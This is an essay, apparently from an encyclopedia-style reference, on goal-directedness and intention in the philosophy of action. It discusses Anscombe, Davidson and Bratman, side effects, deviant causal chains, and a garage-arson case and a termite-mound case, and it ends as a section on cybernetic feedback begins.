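# Goal-directedness and intention: telling whether an agent acted on a purpose when the outcome goes beyond its plan

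## Goals, purposes, intentions, and outcomes beyond the plan

A thing is goal-directed when its behaviour is organised to reach or maintain some state as circumstances change. Intention is narrower. It is an agent's commitment to doing something or bringing something about, and it guides the agent's later plans and actions. A thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees is goal-directed in a broad sense, but hardly anyone would say it has an intention. A person saving for a house has both a goal and an intention. Spiders, ant colonies, companies and computer programs are harder to classify, and their classification depends on which account of goals and intentions one accepts. Most of these accounts come from the philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy concerned with the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it.

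The choice between accounts matters little when agents get exactly what they set out to get, but it matters more when the outcome goes beyond the plan. The extra result may be something the agent was after, an unwanted side effect it accepted, an accident, or the product of a larger system in which the agent plays a small part. An onlooker who sees only the result often cannot tell which, yet people treat these cases very differently. Bridewell (2022) points out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that the law separates crimes planned in advance from crimes of passion, and both from negligence, where nobody intended the harm.

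### Consciousness, intention, purpose and goal

Awareness, intention, purpose and goals are distinct, and an agent can have any one of them without another. In conversation, people use "she knew what she was doing" (awareness), "she meant to" (intention), "she did it on purpose" (purpose) and "she was after the money" (a goal) to say much the same thing.

A goal is a state towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not that state is represented by anything, such as a belief, an image or a stored number. A purpose is an end that the agent itself acts for. Being conscious here means having experiences, including the experience of doing something. A man who feels a sneeze coming and then sneezes is conscious throughout but has no purpose in sneezing. When someone's fingers work a sweet wrapper loose while she concentrates on a conversation, the movements have a goal but she does not notice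 them. An intention can exist without any behaviour. A reviewer may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, and she still intends to write it while she is asleep.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to define, because writers use the word differently. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) says that to act purposively is to fit one's actions to a purpose in whatever way one can. Infants, dogs and rats all do this without any sign of reflecting on reasons, and adults often do too. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave starts to run, and may be unable to say whether the idea was to reach the bus in time or to let the driver see a person running. The running has a purpose, but the runner never considered why running would help. Butterfill distinguishes such acts from those that people do partly because they are aware of a reason for them, and counts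 both as purposive. Other philosophers reserve the word for acts that carry out an intention, which would exclude the rat's behavior. In what follows, a purpose is an end the agent itself acts for. This definition leaves open whether having a purpose requires an intention, because the main accounts disagree about that.

### Levels of action

An older version of the entry *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) sorts behaviour into four levels. The lowest is unconscious or involuntary behaviour, such as coughing, blinking, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure. People do these things in some minimal sense, although they are usually passive throughout.

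The standard illustration of goal-directed activity is a spider walking across a table. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1978 that the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and that those movements have the aim of getting it from one place to another. Suppose instead that a child has tied strings to the legs and works them like a puppet's. The legs may move in exactly the same way, but the spider is not walking. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as that between a person raising her arm and someone else lifting it for her. He concluded, in a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, that no explanation of the contrast may rely on "distinctive higher faculties" or on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders", and he thought intention was one of those concepts.

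The argument depends on the claim that the two contrasts are the same. A critic can grant that the spider is active but deny that what makes it active also makes a human deed an action. The current version of *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fire burning a log from ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, which act in a sense in which the fire does not. It then sets apart the things human beings do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle supports the critic by treating these intentional acts as exercises of reason. It is also uncertain whether every spider belongs with the ants and the cat. The hunting spider *Portia labiata* takes detours that let it approach a spitting spider while avoiding the end that spits, and some scientists would describe this behavior in terms that Frankfurt withheld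 from spiders.

The spider case depends heavily on what "directly controls" means, which a human example helps to clarify. A woman whose left arm is paralysed might use her right arm to push it along a chosen path. She performs the movement of her right arm. Although she steers the left arm all the way, its movement is an effect of what she does, just as a light coming on is an effect of her pressing a switch.

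On the third level, intentional action, the agent has typically adopted the goal after weighing her options, and she is aware of what she is doing and for what purpose. The fourth level is autonomous action by self-conscious agents. In his later work, Frankfurt explains this partly as acting on a desire with which one identifies. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she were rid of the craving acts intentionally, but on this view the act is not fully her own.

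These levels classify pieces of behaviour, and one person may pass through several of them in a minute. They do not correspond exactly to how conscious the behaviour is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the unnoticed finger movements on the sweet wrapper at the same level as the spider's behaviour, rather than at the lowest level, because they are directed at a goal.

### Three uses of "intention", and one false friend

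Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped most later work on the subject, opens by distinguishing intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. A woman who decides on Monday to paint her front door at the weekend has an intention for the future. When she levers the lid off the paint tin on Saturday, she acts intentionally, and with the intention of painting the door. The word "intention" seems to mean nearly the same thing in each use, but it is difficult to say what the three have in common. Bridewell, following Michael Bratman, calls the intention she forms on Monday "future-directed" and the kind that supports action in the moment "present-directed".

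An intention for the future is easy to confuse with a forecast because "I'm going to take the later train" and "I'm going to miss the train" have the same grammar. Anscombe distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify them. The speaker would support the forecast with evidence, such as the taxi being stuck in traffic, but would defend the intention by explaining why the later train is worth taking.

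A person can also do what they intended without doing it intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man who intends to skip breakfast, but then skips it only because he forgot about it, has not skipped it intentionally, since his intention played no part in his skipping it.

The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the usual example, from Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and thereby alerts a burglar he did not know was there. Davidson and Anscombe held that he performs one action with several true descriptions, and that it is intentional as "turning on the light" but unintentional as "alerting the burglar". Other philosophers count several actions here, or one long process with parts. On all of these views, the question "did he do it intentionally?" can be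 answered only once someone specifies what "it" refers to.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and is distinct from intention despite the similar spelling. My belief that it is raining is about the weather, but it doesn't involve intending to do anything. The word is medieval, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *intendere*, to be directed towards some goal or thing, which explains its resemblance to "intention". Franz Brentano brought it back into use in the late nineteenth century. Intentions have intentionality because they are about the things people intend, but so do hopes, beliefs and fears. The two terms are easiest to confuse in the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Bridewell warns his readers, "intentional" there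 refers to aboutness, not specifically to acting on purpose.

### Five ways to go beyond a plan

An outcome beyond the plan is a result of an agent's behaviour that exceeds what the agent set out to bring about, whether or not the agent foresaw it. At least five different kinds of outcome fit this definition.

One kind of outcome beyond the plan is the foreseen side effect, a result that the agent expects but that is neither her end nor a means to it. Suppose a woman drills into a wall to put up a shelf, knowing that the noise will wake the baby next door. She doesn't want to wake the baby, and waking it doesn't help her put up the shelf. Philosophers disagree about how to describe even simple cases like this. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By her test, an act is intentional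 if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and she notes that his reply is not among the answers the test allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless describes such a man, if he is paid to pump and continues after learning of the poison, as poisoning the household intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths.

An action can also have consequences that the agent did not foresee. Somebody who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee reached for the book intentionally but spilled the coffee by accident. A single spill cannot settle why the person reached, but repeated spills might. Bridewell points out that if a person knocked over a cup every time they reached for a book, one would begin to suspect that the book was an excuse.

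When an agent succeeds by luck, she gets the result she wanted, and only the way it came about lies outside her plan. Suppose a beginner at darts aims at the bullseye with every throw, hits it with the first dart and misses with the next two. In experiments that Bridewell reports, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people expect an intentional action to involve skill, meaning the ability to carry out the intention reliably, so many people would call the first hit a happy accident. Malle and Knobe also found that people expect the agent to know that she is carrying out her intention. Suppose a woman means to give away her old coat but cannot find it, and drives a box of other things to the donation centre without knowing that her mother has already packed the coat. She has given the coat away as she wanted, but hardly intentionally. In Davidson's example, a man shoots at his victim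 and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The killer wanted that death and his shot caused it, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the man intentionally.

An agent may also adopt a new goal while carrying out a plan. Someone goes out to buy a loaf of rye bread, sees a cake in the bakery window and decides to take it to a friend. She had not planned to buy the cake when she left the house, but she bought it on purpose, so the difference between her shopping list and what she bought is not an error. Intentions are also often open-ended from the start. In Bridewell's example, a shopper intends to buy rye bread "and maybe something else". If that shopper buys a cake, it is unclear whether she has gone beyond her plan or filled a gap in it.

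Finally, the acts of many agents can produce a result that none of them aimed at. People walking to the station each cut across a corner of the park to save half a minute, and by the end of the summer they have worn a path. The path is useful and sensibly placed, so a newcomer might well suppose that somebody had laid it out.

The boundaries between these are not fixed. A person may think a result has only a fair chance of happening, which puts it somewhere between the noise of the drill and the spilt coffee. A side effect can also become an aim. If the woman with the drill falls out with her neighbours and starts doing her repairs during the baby's nap, the wall and the noise are the same as before, but waking the baby is now part of her reason for drilling.

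### Two test cases

Two cases will serve to compare the accounts, and each account has to give a verdict on both.

A man burns down his own garage to collect the insurance money. His neighbour's car is parked against the garage wall, and he knows that the fire will destroy it. He bears the neighbour no grudge, and the loss of the car does nothing for his claim. He would be relieved to find that the neighbour had driven off for the day, but he lights the fire anyway. Nobody disputes that he intends to burn the garage as a means to the money. People do dispute whether he intended to destroy the car, whether he destroyed it intentionally, and whether its destruction was a goal of what he did. An account may answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

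The second case has no planner. Termites build a mound far larger than any one of them, with a structure that keeps air moving through the nest. No termite has a plan of the mound; each worker carries and drops soil in response to what it meets close by. The ventilation is not an accident like the spilt coffee, since colonies of the same species repeatedly build such mounds and depend on the air. Ventilation might not be a goal at all. If it is, it could belong to the single termite, to the colony, or only to the observer's way of describing them. An account that treats it as a goal must also say whether anything in or about the mound acts *for* that goal, since that is what would make the ventilation a purpose.

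## The view that acting on a purpose takes an intention

Many philosophers have held that acting for an end requires an intention. On this view, a man who burns down his garage has a purpose because he means to collect the insurance, while rain that puts the fire out has none because rain cannot intend anything. Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman largely shaped the modern view, but they understood intention differently. Anscombe took "intentional" to mark a way of describing what happens. Davidson took an intentional action to be a movement with a certain kind of mental cause, and Bratman took an intention to be part of a plan.

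### The question "Why?"

In Anscombe's test for intentional action, the question "Why?" asks for a reason for acting. This looks circular, since anyone unsure what an intentional action is will be just as unsure what a reason for acting is. Anscombe saw this difficulty herself, and *Anscombe’s Intention*, a digital essay for students from God and the Good Life, reprints the passage in which she illustrates it. Someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that he thought he saw a face at the window, which made him jump. His explanation answers the question "Why?" and isn't evidence that the cup would fall, but it isn't a reason for knocking over a cup either. It can't be ruled out as a reason just because the face came before the fall, since "He killed my father" also mentions something earlier and is a reason for killing a man.

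Anscombe responds by sorting people's answers to the question "Why are you doing that?" according to whether the person accepts the question or refuses it. Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" refuses it. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Although there is only one act of sawing, he can explain why he is sawing a plank but not why he is sawing Smith's plank.

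People also refuse the question by replying that a movement was involuntary. That word needs explaining as much as "intentional" does, so Anscombe relies instead on a difference in how people know things. Someone falling asleep may feel her leg jerk. She knows without looking that it jerked, but she could learn the cause only by investigating, as a doctor would. The person who jumped at the face at the window, by contrast, knows straight away what startled him. Anscombe calls the face a "mental cause" of his jump, and says that it differs from a motive such as revenge because ideas of good and harm have no part in it. The avenger sees his father's death as a harm and means to do harm in return. Some answers, such as "I put it down because he told me to", fall between a cause and a reason, and she does not insist on classifying them as one or the other.

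Someone who answers "For no particular reason" when asked why they are doing something still accepts the question, much as someone who answers "None" accepts the question of how much money is in their pocket. Doodling for no particular reason can therefore be intentional. But Anscombe argues that if nobody could ever give any other answer, there would be no question "Why?" and no intentional action.

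She also denies that an extra feature accompanying an act, such as an inner push, makes it intentional. The same movement can be intentional when described as sawing a plank and unintentional when described as sawing Smith's plank, so no feature of the movement alone could make it intentional.

### The man at the pump

Her main example is a man working the handle of a pump that fills the drinking-water cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The party chiefs who control a great state live in the house with their families. The chiefs are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if the people in the house die, some good men will come to power, and he has told the pumper all this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down and certain muscles contract.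 His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm.

All of these are true descriptions of what the man is doing, and we can sort them by asking "Why?" If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he can say that he hadn't noticed it. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is pumping water. Anscombe points out that the answers form a series: he moves his arm to pump, he pumps to replenish the water supply, and he replenishes the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer redescribes the same activity in wider terms and gives the intention with which he does what the previous answer described. She counts all of this as one action, and the last description gives the intention with which he does everything earlier in the series. The rhythm and the shadow also result from his pumping,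 but they are not part of the series.

If the questioner keeps asking, the man may say that he wants to save the Jews, or to put the good men in power. These answers no longer describe anything happening at the pump, only the further intention with which he pumps. Anscombe notes that even "he is poisoning them" is awkward, since nobody in the house has drunk anything yet and it is hard to say when he does it.

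She adds a condition on acting "in order to" do something. If the man is pumping in order to poison the household, he must treat the remark "but pumping won't poison them" as an objection, for instance by disputing it or by stopping. If he accepts it and pumps on exactly as before, then he was not pumping in order to poison them.

The pumper who knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job gives an answer that Anscombe's test does not allow. She asks how far a man's word can settle the matter, since it might seem that anyone could escape an intention by disowning it. It makes a difference to her whether pumping is his usual job. If the poisoner has hired him to pump water that he knows is poisoned, he cannot claim that he meant only to pump water and collect his pay. He may care only about the money, but pumping poisoned water is what he agreed to do for it. Nor can he change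 what he is doing by telling himself, as he works the handle, that he means only to earn a living. Anscombe thinks that an agent has authority over his own intentions in many cases, but his circumstances and his other behaviour must support what he says.

### Knowledge without observation

The man at the pump knows what he is doing without watching his arm. Similarly, a person writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing, although she would have to look to see whether the chalk had left a mark. Anscombe calls this knowledge non-observational and makes it central to her account. She resists the view that the writer knows two separate things, her intention from inside and the marks on the board by looking, because it places the action in the mind and treats what happens on the board as a mere result.

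Her alternative begins with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up containing the same words. If the man's list says butter but he has bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he would be foolish to correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should change it. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is more like the shopper's list than the detective's, in that a mismatch can show a fault in the action. But someone who goes shopping in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her list, and comes home without any, has not made a mistake in performance.

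This comparison is useful when an outcome goes beyond the plan, because the detective lists everything the shopper bought, whether or not he meant to buy it. An extra item may be a slip or something he decided to buy in the shop, and we cannot tell which from the detective's list alone.

It is harder to explain how an agent can know what she is doing when things go wrong. Anscombe imagines someone directing the construction of a building without seeing it. He knows what his workers are doing because he gave the orders, but if they ignore the orders, it is unclear what he knows. Many readers have concluded that practical knowledge is in some sense independent of what happens. Ozaltun disagrees, and thinks that for Anscombe the agent's knowledge is knowledge of what happens.

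In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) gives a counterexample to the claim that an agent who does something intentionally must know that he is doing it. A man is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. If the copies come through, he may have been making them intentionally without knowing it. Davidson says the man knew only that he was trying. Davidson keeps a weaker requirement, that an agent must know what he is doing under some description.

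A defender of Anscombe can reply that a person making ten copies can usually check and correct them. If the bottom sheet is blank, the man goes over the words again, and he knew all along that he was making ten copies, just as a builder knows she is building a house before it has a roof. But this reply does not cover a man who has one attempt and no chance to look. The defender could say that his success is too much like a lucky throw at darts to be intentional, which seems harsh if he presses hard and is good at it. The defender could instead say that his practical knowledge covers only what he is trying to do. That would save the claim about knowledge, but on Ozaltun's reading it gives up what Anscombe was defending. The copying example seems to show that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding.

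### Reasons as causes

Davidson's own account starts from the explanations people give for what they do. Larry, for example, goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. In Davidson's 1963 terms, Larry has a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude need not be a strong desire. Di Nucci reports in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) that Davidson also allowed for urges, moral views, economic prejudices and social conventions. The belief has to fit the description under which the person acts. For example, someone flips a switch intentionally if she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

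Davidson also claimed, more controversially, that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of his walk to the barber's, but he goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, we can explain the difference between a reason Larry merely has and the reason he acts on only by saying that the second caused him to go.

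Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but that nobody could intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Davidson with the example of sunburn. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. The logical connection is between the descriptions of the cause and the effect.

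Philosophers who reject the causal account still need a way to tell which of Larry's two reasons he acted on. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon do this by asking what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon hold that such facts depend on what her action is directed at and require no causal link between a desire and a movement. A follower of Davidson will ask what makes it true that she would not have eaten unhealthy asparagus, and will suspect that the answer is a cause. But both sides can agree on how to find out which reason she acted on, so the practice of explaining actions by reasons does not show which side is right.

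### How far an action extends

Davidson used intention to say which events in a person's life are her actions. A person can spill coffee intentionally by tipping out a cup that she knows holds coffee. If she tips out the cup on purpose but believes it holds tea, she spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still her action. If somebody jogs her hand, the spilling is not her action. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description. For example, if an officer fires a torpedo at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action because he intentionally fired at that ship.

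In Davidson's example, a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Because he moved his finger intentionally, each consequence of that movement provides another description of what he did. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because a speaker can stretch the description of an act to include a distant result or squeeze it back to the movement of a finger. Alerting the burglar is therefore something the man did, even though he did not intend it.

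Davidson holds that describing an act by more of its effects does not make those effects part of the act. In his example, which resembles *Hamlet*, a queen moves her hand, pours poison into the king's ear and so kills him. If killing him were a further act, she would still have something to do after moving her hand, but all that remains is for the poison to take effect. Oddly, this implies that she has killed the king before he is dead. Davidson proposed one solution to this puzzle about when the killing takes place, and later replaced it with another.

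On Davidson's definition of agency, poisoning the household and beating out a rhythm are equally things the man at the pump does. Anscombe would mostly agree, but she and Davidson differ over whether he knows he is contracting his muscles. On Anscombe's account, the man can say he didn't know. Davidson thinks that a man who raises his arm knows he is doing, and intends to do, whatever his body needs to do to get the arm up. Contracting the muscles is what his body needs to do, so he knows of it under that natural description. This knowledge is minimal, since anyone has it about any movement she makes on purpose, but Davidson's definition requires nothing more.

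The accordion effect does not apply to every cause. A boy who swings a bat, hits a ball and breaks a window has broken the window, but people do not say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was also a cause. Davidson took this as evidence that ordinary speech treats the consequences of actions in a special way. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman disagree in *Agents and Their Actions*, arguing that there are inanimate agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Absent-mindedly working a sweet wrapper loose during a conversation may be one such action. If Alvarez and Hyman are right, Davidson described an important class of actions but did not find what all actions have in common. He himself admitted that his essay on agency did not answer its central question of what makes a movement an action.

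### Deviant causal chains

Davidson was among the first to point out a difficulty for the causal account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought that he wants this and could do it so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip, and they caused his hands to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally, and it is doubtful that he acted at all.

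Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the mind and the movement. In the case of the victim trampled by wild pigs, it goes wrong later, because the killer fires intentionally but the shot leads to the death in a strange way. Both cases show that an intentional action needs a mental cause that is not only the right one but also works in the right way. Defenders of the causal account have to explain what that way is without using the idea of acting intentionally.

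One proposal requires the intention to cause the movement immediately, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. This excludes the climber as described, but neural events lie between every intention and every movement, so the proposal has to specify which intermediate causes it rules out. Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to what the task needs. A climber who was letting go intentionally would open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, or if he noticed that a safety latch fastened it to his hips, whereas the frightened climber's hands would go limp regardless. Peacocke saw that this condition is still too weak, because a brain scientist could read a man's intentions and move his limbs to match them exactly. The movements would respond perfectly to the situation, but the scientist would be in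 control of them, as the child with the strings controls Frankfurt's spider.

The case of the pigs needs a different condition. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require that the agent be following a plan and that events unfold much as her evidence led her to expect, though the second requirement doesn't apply if she succeeds through a reliable skill. The killer planned for his bullet to kill the victim, and the pigs were not part of that plan, so he did not kill intentionally. It is less clear whether he does if his bullet glances off a gatepost and hits the victim anyway. Any line between small and large departures from a plan is likely to be vague, but people's judgements about such killings are vague in much the same cases.

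Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to identify actions by what comes before them. He asked instead whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and so never touch the wheel or the brake, but the car is still under his guidance as long as he is ready and able to step in. Kieran Setiya has built guidance into a causal account by requiring a desire to keep guiding the behaviour as well as start it.

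Di Nucci thinks the causal account should be abandoned. He argues that everyone finds the climber and the pigs convincing because in both cases the agent has no control over what happens, which suggests that acting requires control and that no account of prior causes supplies it. He grants that this intuition alone does not refute the causal account, because a better causal theory might explain it. He also grants that guidance may depend on causal mechanisms and that desires and beliefs may be among the causes of action. He objects to the claim that an action must come from a mental state with exactly the right content. The deviant cases support his point about control, but they do not show that an agent could have this kind of control without wanting or intending anything, and he says he has not worked out a full account of it.

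### Intentions as parts of plans

Davidson at first hoped to explain all talk of intention through actions and their reasons, but he later came to think that intending to do something in the future was the basic case and the hardest to explain. Bratman made this kind of intention the centre of his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In setting out his argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may want clean teeth and know that she needs a dentist for that, but she will not set off until she intends to go. Her desire is one consideration among others, while an intention settles whether she will go, at least until something reopens the question.

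Bratman thinks that people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later actions. They therefore form partial plans in advance and fill in the details as they go. An intention prompts a person to work out the means, rules out conflicting plans and guides action towards its object. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. Because she intends to go, she starts looking at trains and turns down an invitation to dinner at home on Friday, since she cannot fit both into one plan. On Friday she watches the departure board, and if her train does not run she looks for another.

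Bratman uses these roles to compare two bombers who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrify the population into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory. He knows that the factory is next to a school and that his bombs will kill the children there. Both men are certain that the children will die, and both go ahead.

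Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when they are in class and which bombs will bring down the building, while Strategic Bomber thinks only about the factory. Suppose each considers ordering some troops to move, and realises that the enemy would respond by evacuating the children. Terror Bomber has to reject the troop movement because it would wreck his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason, since an empty school would not affect his. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would change his target, while Strategic Bomber would fly on to the factory. The deaths play all three roles for Terror Bomber and none for Strategic Bomber, so Bratman concludes that only Terror Bomber intends them.

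One objection is that if Strategic Bomber is thoughtful, he has compared the whole course of events, including the destroyed factory and the dead children, with the alternatives, and chosen it. He therefore seems to have chosen the deaths, and so to intend them. Bratman replies that a person can choose between whole courses of events without intending everything in the one she picks. After the choice, Strategic Bomber still has no reason to plan for the deaths or adjust his actions to make sure they happen. This reply is convincing if an intention is whatever plays the three roles. Whether the lack of intention also excuses him morally, as the doctrine of double effect might suggest, is a separate question.

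### Doing something intentionally without intending it

According to what philosophers call the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that. Bratman argued against this view with an example about video games. An ambidextrous man plays two games at once, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games. If he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, both games shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but because hitting a target is difficult, he reasonably decides that going for both gives him the best chance of hitting one. He hits the left target by skill, in the way he was trying to.

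The man clearly hit the left-hand target intentionally. If the Simple View is right, he intended to hit it, and he must also have intended to hit the right-hand target, because he was trying to hit that one in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together. Such intentions are irrational because they cannot be parts of one workable plan, yet he was not irrational to play as he did. Bratman concludes that the man did not intend to hit the left-hand target, although he hit it intentionally.

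Di Nucci names Frederick Adams and Hugh McCann among the few philosophers who accept the Simple View. McCann replied that the consistency requirement is not enough to refute the view. He argued that if it is irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible, it should be just as irrational to try for both, yet the player sensibly does so. Another possible answer is that the player intended only to hit one target or the other. That is probably true, but it leaves out part of what was guiding him, since he was steering a missile at one particular target with his left hand.

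Bratman says that a "guiding desire" to hit the left-hand target steers the man's hand. Like an intention, the desire directs his effort, but it does not rule out the conflicting aim of hitting the other target. He acts in order to hit the left-hand target, so hitting it is one of his purposes, even though on Bratman's account he does not intend it. Someone who accepts the example can still say that acting on a purpose takes some intention, since the man intends to play and to hit something, but not that each purpose needs its own intention.

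### Animals and infants

A cat stalking a bird seems to have a purpose, and so does a baby who pulls a blanket towards her to get the toy on it. Neither can answer the question "Why?" or seems to have much of a plan. If acting on a purpose takes an intention, then either the cat and the baby have intentions or they do not act on purposes. Both conclusions may seem hard to believe.

Anscombe holds that the cat has an intention. Wittgenstein had written of the natural expression of an intention, and she objected that a cat's movements no more express its intention than a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. As Aucouturier (2021) explains, Anscombe thought that expressions of intention are always conventional, like orders, and that animals can have intentions they cannot express. People ask why the cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking that bird, pointing out that its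 eye is fixed on the bird. The question applies to what the cat does even though the cat cannot answer it. This fits Anscombe's claim that "intentional" refers to a form of description of events, because the animal does not have to supply the description.

But she also thought that people's own knowledge of what they are doing determines the descriptions under which their actions are intentional. No such knowledge seems to fix the description of the cat's behaviour, so an observer has to go by its movements and surroundings. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, argues that the ways intentions show themselves in speechless animals differ substantially from the conventional expressions that language-users have. That is plausible, but it makes the cat's intention less like that of the man at the pump than the shared word suggests. Babies at first show their intentions as speechless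 animals do, and they acquire the conventional expressions as they learn to say what they are doing.

Davidson's theory makes it much harder to count animals as agents. His criterion requires an intention, which requires beliefs, and he argued in other papers that a creature without language has no beliefs. If so, the cat performs no actions, however well it hunts, and the baby does not pull the blanket towards her on purpose. A philosopher can avoid this conclusion by keeping the causal account, dropping the argument about language, and attributing to the cat a desire for the bird and a belief about where it is. Most people who find the causal account attractive would probably do this, since it is easier to believe that a hunting cat acts on purpose than that thought requires language.

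Bratman did not think that every purposive agent is a planner. A creature can act on its desires and beliefs without settling anything in advance, and many animals and very young children may well live like that. This is the most believable of the answers, but it gives up the general claim that acting on a purpose takes an intention. If the cat has a purpose without a plan, and intentions are parts of plans, then some things act for ends without intending anything. The claim must then either be limited to adults and other creatures that plan, or use a thinner notion of intention than Bratman's.

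### The garage and the termite mound

The man who burns down his garage knows that he is also burning his neighbour's car, so he cannot reject Anscombe's question by saying he didn't know. He can reply that he has no interest in the car and only wants the insurance money. The hired pumper gives a similar reply when he says he was only doing his job, but he accepted money for the very thing he disowns. By Anscombe's test, the man does not destroy the car intentionally. She would call its destruction voluntary, because he knew the fire would destroy it and could have prevented this by not setting the fire. His behaviour still has to support his story, and it would not if he had rolled the car closer to the wall the night before.

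Davidson gives a similar example, in which Smith sets his house on fire to collect the insurance. Smith's desire for the money is a cause of his action, and the burning house is an effect of that action. In the garage case, the ruined car is another effect, so the man burned the car in the same act as lighting the fire. But the act was not intentional under the description "burning the car", because he had no favourable attitude towards destroying the car and did not believe that destroying it would help him get the money.

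Bratman's three roles for intention also imply that the man does not intend to destroy the car and that its destruction is not his goal. He never has to work out how to make sure that the car burns. If the neighbour wanted to borrow a parking space across the street that evening, the plan would give the man no reason to refuse. If the car failed to catch fire, he would leave it alone. Bratman's view still allows that the man destroys the car intentionally, because Bratman separates what a person does intentionally from what the person intends. He accepts that people sometimes call a foreseen result intentional when the agent had a serious reason to avoid it.

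Nothing similar applies to the termites. A follower of Anscombe could perhaps ask why a worker carries soil to a place and drops it, but the answer would concern the soil or whatever the worker has just met. The answer could not be that the worker is building a ventilation system, because its behaviour does not depend on whether the finished mound will move air. For Davidson, the worker has no beliefs and so performs no actions, which leaves no intentional act whose description could be extended to include the mound. Bratman would find no plan in the worker, or in the colony unless a colony can plan. All three accounts imply that the ventilation is not a purpose of any termite. None of these accounts explains why colonies of the same species keep building mounds that move air, or settles whether moving air could be a goal that nobody intends.

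## The view that goals need no mind

Many philosophers and scientists think that moving air could be a goal of the termites' building even though no termite intends it. On their view, a system's goals depend on the organisation or history of its behaviour, and a system can have the right kind without beliefs or intentions, though they disagree about what the right kind is. They also face an old worry that a goal looks like a cause that comes after its effect. A cat stalks a bird before catching it, so the catch can't be what makes the cat stalk. The easy answer is that the cat's desire for the bird comes first and explains the stalking, but those who explain goals without desires need a different answer.

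### Feedback

An influential answer came from engineering. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues defined behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that can be detected from outside. This definition covers a stone's flight as well as a cat's hunting, so they had to divide behaviour into kinds.

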